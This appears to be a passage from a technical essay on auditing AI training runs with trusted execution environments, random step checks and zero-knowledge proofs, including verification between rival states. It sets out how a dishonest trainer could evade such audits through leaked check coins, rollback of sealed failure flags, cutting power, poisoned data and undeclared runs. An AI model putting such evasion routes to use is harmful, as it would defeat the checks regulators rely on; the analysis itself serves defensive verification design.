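Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines. This holds if a company trains its model on servers rented from an independent cloud provider, because the provider can vouch for the machine and the company never touches it. If the company owns the data centre, the certificate proves only that the machine is held by the company being audited. GINN and AFTUNE have the same problem, because their clients distrust the cloud provider that holds the machines.

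If an audit replays records after the run, as AFTUNE does, the TEE could be in a building the client trusts. The trainer would then have to send its confidential records there and trust that nobody in the building attacks the TEE to read them. In Ge and colleagues' protocol, the TEE must be near the GPU because the two exchange messages at every step, so a regulator would need to seal or guard the TEE on the trainer's premises.

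### Keeping the coins secret

A trainer can often tell from the TEE's workload when a step is being checked, but this doesn't help the trainer predict later checks, because a separate, independent coin flip decides each one. The TEE's program must preserve this independence even when it is busy. If it skipped checks whenever its queue was full, the trainer could wait for a full queue and then cheat without being caught. In the protocol, the TEE pauses training instead of skipping checks.

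The program has to preserve this independence even when it is busy. If it skipped checks whenever its queue was full, the trainer could wait for a full queue and then cheat undetected. The TEE in the protocol instead pauses training when the queue is full.

A leak of the current coin before the submission is final would do much more damage, even if it happened rarely. Suppose a trainer learns the coin in advance on 5 percent of the 14,210 steps in a RoBERTa run, or about 710 steps. The TEE will leave about 640 of these unchecked, and the trainer can falsify them all without any risk of detection. Under the auditor's formula, however, the chance of falsifying even 50 steps undetected is only one in 194.

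Ge and colleagues draw each coin only after the submission arrives, so there should be no current coin to leak. Whether someone could still predict a coin depends on how the program generates its random numbers. If it computes the coins from a stored seed, anyone who reads the seed can compute every later coin. If it takes fresh randomness from the hardware each time, nothing in memory predicts the next coin.

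*SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on an AMD machine can extract data from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to researchers who inferred data in a TDX machine from its patterns of memory use. Intel says programmers can prevent this by writing code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Ge and colleagues leave all such side channels out of their security analysis.

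### What happens after a failed audit

If a trainer may restart after failing an audit, the audit only delays an attack. Even an attack with 50 false steps at an audit rate of 0.1 passes after about 194 attempts on average.

Failed attempts can be much shorter than full runs. In one of their attacks on RoBERTa, Ge and colleagues placed all the false steps about a fifth of the way through training. If each failed run ends there, 193 failures take as long as about 39 complete runs. An audited run of RoBERTa-large on the duplicate-question task takes about 5.3 hours, so the trainer would need roughly nine days on one GPU to get a certificate for a model with 50 false steps.

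Ge and colleagues have the trusted execution environment (TEE) record a failure as a flag in sealed storage, and this record is meant to be permanent. The TEE encrypts the flag with a key that only it can obtain, then stores the result on an ordinary disk. The owner can't forge sealed data, but it can copy the disk before the run and restore the copy after a failure. The restored data still decrypts correctly but doesn't contain the flag.

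In a rollback attack, someone restarts a program from an old copy of its saved state. *Chimera* (2026) notes that TEEs in general do not guarantee that a program resumes in the state in which it stopped. A counter that only goes up would reveal an old copy, but *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) explains that TEEs for whole virtual machines have no such counter built in. SGX had them, but each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counters could wear out within days. A trusted party outside the machine therefore has to keep the count.

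A trainer might also stop the TEE before it can write the flag. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, so the owner can shut down the virtual machine at any time. The trainer knows which steps it falsified, so if the TEE becomes busy right after one of them, the trainer can cut the power before the check finishes. This timing signal doesn't reveal future coins, but it would let the trainer keep the failure from being recorded. An outside party could prevent this by registering every run when it starts and counting an unfinished run as a failure. Honest runs crash too, so the rules would probably have to allow a few restarts.

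Long runs usually save their state to disk so they can continue after a crash, which makes rollback more dangerous. If the trainer can restore the TEE to the moment before an unlucky check, it has to repeat only that step instead of the whole run. The last column of the table assumes a saved state before every step and a new coin flip after each restoration.

| False steps, at an audit rate of 0.1 | Pass at the first attempt | Pass within three attempts | Average attempts needed | Average restorations needed |
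|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 72% | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 194 | 5.6 |

Allowing three attempts does little harm if an attack needs 50 false steps, but it helps a trainer who needs only ten. Unrestricted restorations would make even the 50-step attack easy.

The record must also be tied to the company. If a flag blocks one TEE instance, the trainer can still start another virtual machine or buy another server.

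### Acceptable data and code

A training run that faithfully follows the declared procedure passes every check even if its data is poisoned. If the declared dataset contains pictures with a backdoor trigger and false labels, the TEE and the GPU both compute gradients from those pictures, and their results differ as little as on any honest step. GINN's clients supply their own data and can inspect it first, but in the setting of Ge and colleagues, the company assembles the dataset.

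Bad data can also weaken a privacy guarantee without any false step. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, and the limit grows with the number of records about the same person. If a company includes ten copies of someone's record, a run with $\varepsilon = 2$ protects that person only at $\varepsilon = 20$. The program in the TEE could look for exact copies, but slightly altered ones would be harder to find.

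A hash of the dataset identifies which data the trainer used but doesn't show whether the data is any good. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) built a system that ties a fine-tuned model to hashes of its code and data, but they list detecting poisoned datasets and models as an unsolved problem. In *SoK*, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed systems that let participants in federated learning prove claims about their data. They conclude that such proofs appear feasible but that few systems use them.

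The same limit applies to code. Asad and colleagues point out that a TEE will correctly attest to a program with a backdoor. Somebody has to read the source code, confirm that it implements the declared training rules and produce the hash that verifiers should expect.

### Runs that nobody declared

An audit covers only the run that the trainer submits. A company can certify a model trained with privacy noise, train another without it on other GPUs, and deploy the second. A user can detect the switch only by comparing the deployed model's hash with the one in the certificate, which is difficult when the company runs the model on its own servers.

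Privacy loss can also add up across several honest runs. If a company releases five models trained on the same records, each certified at $\varepsilon = 2$, the total under the standard rule for combining guarantees can be up to $\varepsilon = 10$. Each certificate is correct, but a regulator who sees only one of them will overestimate the protection.

### Verifying large training runs between rivals

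Some researchers want states that distrust each other to be able to verify compliance with limits on AI training. A state could own the data centre, employ the guards and pressure the chip maker, so the assumptions about hardware are much harder to accept than in a commercial audit.

Attested hardware is appealing because much of it already exists. Aguirre and Millet use the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to record the software, the data and the resulting model. They argue that an auditor can't confirm a model's origin by training it again, because the same code and data can give different parameters, so the hardware has to certify each step as it happens. Deterministic training methods published since then weaken this argument, though repeating a large run would still be very expensive. Aguirre and Millet's prototype handles only fine-tuning, and no outside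 party had audited it when they published.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that a handful of companies make this hardware and that an international agreement can't depend on any one company's supply chain. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach data centres. Their own proposal is for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset:

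1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the initial parameters.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices that belong to the auditor, called network taps, copy the traffic between the servers and hash it.
3. Once the trainer can no longer change its hashes, the auditor picks steps at random.
4. The trainer repeats those steps and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the declared computation leads to both the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

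Without the taps, a trainer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that its cluster never performed, while the chips trained something else. The proof must reproduce every bit, so this scheme has no tolerance in which a trainer could hide a deviation. This requires training to be deterministic, which accounts for most of the estimated overhead of 2 to 10 percent.

Zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs require far too much computation, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid much of it by proving only sampled steps. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), and both are important in current systems. The taps capture only traffic between servers, so they would not detect training that fits inside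 one server.

For early use, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would accept replacing the auditor's taps with network cards that attest to their own software. The cards are quicker to install but protect less well against an opponent who can tamper with firmware or the supply chain.

Other designs replace the proofs with later recomputation. The trainer keeps the recorded traffic and gives the verifier only hashes of it. When the verifier challenges a random part of the record, the trainer brings that data into an isolated computing room on its own site. Each side recomputes the result on processors it trusts, and they compare the outputs before anything leaves the room. The two sides don't have to trust the same chip, which supporters consider important because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. But both sides have to accept cameras, inspections and perhaps permanent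 guards.

A mismatch does not show whether the trainer cheated or a machine made an error. A company can repeat a failed run under supervision, but between rival states a false alarm could end the agreement, so they would need to settle in advance how to investigate a mismatch. They would also need another way to find hidden data centres, such as tracking chip sales, because taps and TEEs can only monitor sites where they are installed.
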